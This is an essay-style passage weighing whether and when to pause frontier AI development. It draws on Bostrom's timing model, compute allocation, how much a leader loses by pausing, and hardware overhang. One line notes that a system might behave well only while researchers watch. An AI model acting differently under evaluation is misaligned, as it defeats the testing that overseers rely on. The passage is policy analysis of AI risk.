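The option-value rule requires that the time gained bring information or preparation that could change a later decision. Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. They point out that a 60-day waiting period would gain about four months.

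How much anyone could learn in four months depends on when those months come. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that safety research will progress fastest just after a very powerful system exists, because researchers can then examine that system instead of its weaker predecessors. His model has weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years. These phases are educated guesses, but if they are roughly right, researchers would learn far more in a month just after such a system exists than in a month today.

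Another part of Bostrom's model shows how quickly testing can help at first. Before any test, the chance that a new system will cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average risk is 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. If it passes one test, very dangerous systems become much less likely and the average risk falls to about 20%. A second pass lowers it to about 12% and a third to 9%, even if nobody improves the system between tests. Later tests help less because they are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

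Real tests may be worse than this, because a system might behave well only while researchers are watching. Test results also help only if the people in charge would act on them.

Some of the benefit may not require a delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model's main case, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower, without delaying capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

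This seriously challenges the case for a pause, because it suggests that computing power for safety may matter more than time. The challenge depends heavily on how fast safety research improves with more chips, which nobody has measured well. If researchers mainly need time to think or to see how a model behaves over months, extra chips won't replace a pause.

### Spending a three-month lead

A developer that pauses mainly loses some of its lead over rivals. Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, and both would otherwise progress at the same speed. It uses 60 days of that lead for safety work while the rival continues. How much of the lead it loses depends on which work it stops and how much the rival relies on copying it.

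| What happens for 60 days | Lead afterward |
|---|---|
| The leader stops completely | 30 days |
| The leader stops completely, but the rival slows to half speed with less to copy | 60 days |
| The leader keeps a new model out of research, and the model would have doubled its speed | 60 days |
| The leader keeps a new model out of research, and the model would have added 25% to its speed | 78 days |

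The second row is realistic for the United States and China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and research, so they would slow down too. By these figures, they would progress at a third to two-thirds of their usual speed.

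The calculation so far leaves no time to fix faults that testing finds. Suppose the leader stops completely and on day 60, with 30 days of lead left, finds a fault that will take 45 days to fix. It can fix the fault and fall 15 days behind, or carry on with a model it knows is unsafe. If it had spent only 30 days testing, it could have finished the repair with 15 days of lead left. A developer should therefore decide how much of its lead to keep for repairs before it decides how long to test.

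A leader that falls behind an equally careful rival loses money and prestige but little safety. The 15 days matter most if the rival would go ahead with a model that has the same fault and the leader could do something useful by getting there first. Companies tend to assume that being first would let them do something useful.

### Slowing down, stopping now or stopping later

Amodei wants to slow down but not stop, because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this last reason more than he argues for it. Amodei's whole position depends on it. A few months well spent may be enough if careful engineering and a moderate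 slowdown can make the risk very small, but otherwise his plan would only delay the catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project wants an immediate pause to allow time for a deal with China. Lifland thinks it would also show Beijing that the United States was serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. Westover adds that people have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, once things get dangerous. Stopping now would require a sacrifice, which makes it convincing. A surprise pause at the last minute might also leave no time for a deal.

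The group has not always agreed on when to start. In August, all its members supported a hard slowdown once a company would rather fire all its software engineers than give up AI, a point their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Only some thought it was clearly right to slow down hard immediately.

Bostrom prefers to move quickly until very powerful AI exists and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it at once would therefore give them more years on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

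That figure compares launching now with never launching, so it is little help in judging a short delay. If people have 40 years left on average, about 0.4% of them will die in the next 60 days. By Bostrom's method, a 60-day delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 0.4 percentage points, and a one-year delay if it reduces it by about 2.5. Those reductions are easy to achieve if safety research is going well. The required reduction becomes large over ten years, and Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most unless the risk starts very high. Someone who also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out, would accept much longer delays.

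Bostrom and the AI Futures Project disagree partly about whether anyone could stop at the right moment. The group also thinks time late in a takeoff is worth more than time now. But a late pause requires people to recognise the moment while everything is speeding up and the companies have the most to gain by continuing. The pause also has to cover companies' internal research, since an unreleased model could still design its successor.

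A pause can come too early. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that nobody can predict exactly when the critical period will come, and that a pause before it might leave no extra time during it. The post recommends limits that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more. Bostrom warns that people who sit through a premature pause may conclude it was pointless and refuse the next one. In Auckland, people lost patience with restrictions that no longer seemed to work, which suggests this worry is realistic.

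A company can adopt a waiting period by itself, but only a government can impose one on its competitors. According to Amodei, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and has backed outside evaluators across the industry. These measures would make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they don't slow AI development themselves. A president who refuses to go further can argue that the United States would give up a known lead for a benefit its own experts disagree about.

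### Rivals, spare chips and theft

The risk that China would overtake the United States during a pause is smaller than America's research lead of a few months suggests, because the United States also has more computing power. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts its advantage in AI computing power at nine to one. As AI systems do more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, and more AI workers in the rest of the economy. The United States could therefore let its research lead shrink and still move faster afterward. This advantage could disappear if export controls failed, and it would matter less if China pooled its chips while American companies divided theirs. It also reduces only the risk of being overtaken, since a country with a ninth of the chips could still build an AI system that nobody can control.

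A long pause can also make the eventual takeoff much faster if companies stop improving their software but keep building data centers. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a proposed deal between the United States and China that would pause software progress from about 2030 while the number of chips kept growing. Computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes a takeoff five times faster, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

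Under the proposal, each country would keep its data centers where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the other's. If the United States cheated, China could enforce the deal only by giving up its own data centers too, along with most of the factories and robots that had come to depend on AI. China would be tempted to join the race instead.

Forethought suggests stopping the construction of chips and data centers first, while letting software improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could allow more chips later, but they would hardly agree to destroy chips they already had. Kennedy started with the quarantine for the same reason. The drawback is that software improvements are easier to steal and hide than new hardware. Some researchers doubt that AI progress would fully catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that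 impressive AI systems attract more researchers, who speed up progress further, and a pause would interrupt that.

The problem is small for short pauses. If computing power grows by 180% a year, as ronbodkin assumes, it would grow by about 18% during a 60-day pause. By Forethought's rule of thumb, the takeoff would be about an eighth faster after the pause.

Theft could cancel the benefit of a pause, because a leading company whose model is stolen loses its remaining lead. But a company that races ahead faces the same risk, and its stolen model would be more dangerous. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet keep out a determined government, so a country that slowed down while improving its security might end up further ahead than one that raced. Westover considers the opposite plan of continuing until AI systems are good enough to help secure the computers, then pausing.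 That might work, but the company would be most vulnerable just before the pause.

### Would anyone start again?

Some opponents fear that a pause would never end. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which would be hard to restart once it stopped. A pause would then probably mean many years of slow progress, while people kept dying of diseases that AI might have cured. Bostrom also lists an indefinite ban among the ways a pause could go wrong.

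KatjaGrace (2026, *Live disagreements with people around me*) thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay paused for an extremely long time. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters say, people won't forget about it. Nixon's temporary suspension of gold payments never ended, but several of his advisers preferred it that way. In an AI pause, by contrast, AI companies, their investors and their customers would press for a restart from the first day.

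The fear of lost investment also applies much more to a complete halt than to a compute cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company would serve its customers with more than twice as much computing power as before, so it could still earn money and pay for its chips. Patients waiting for a new treatment would lose more, since they would have to rely on existing models.
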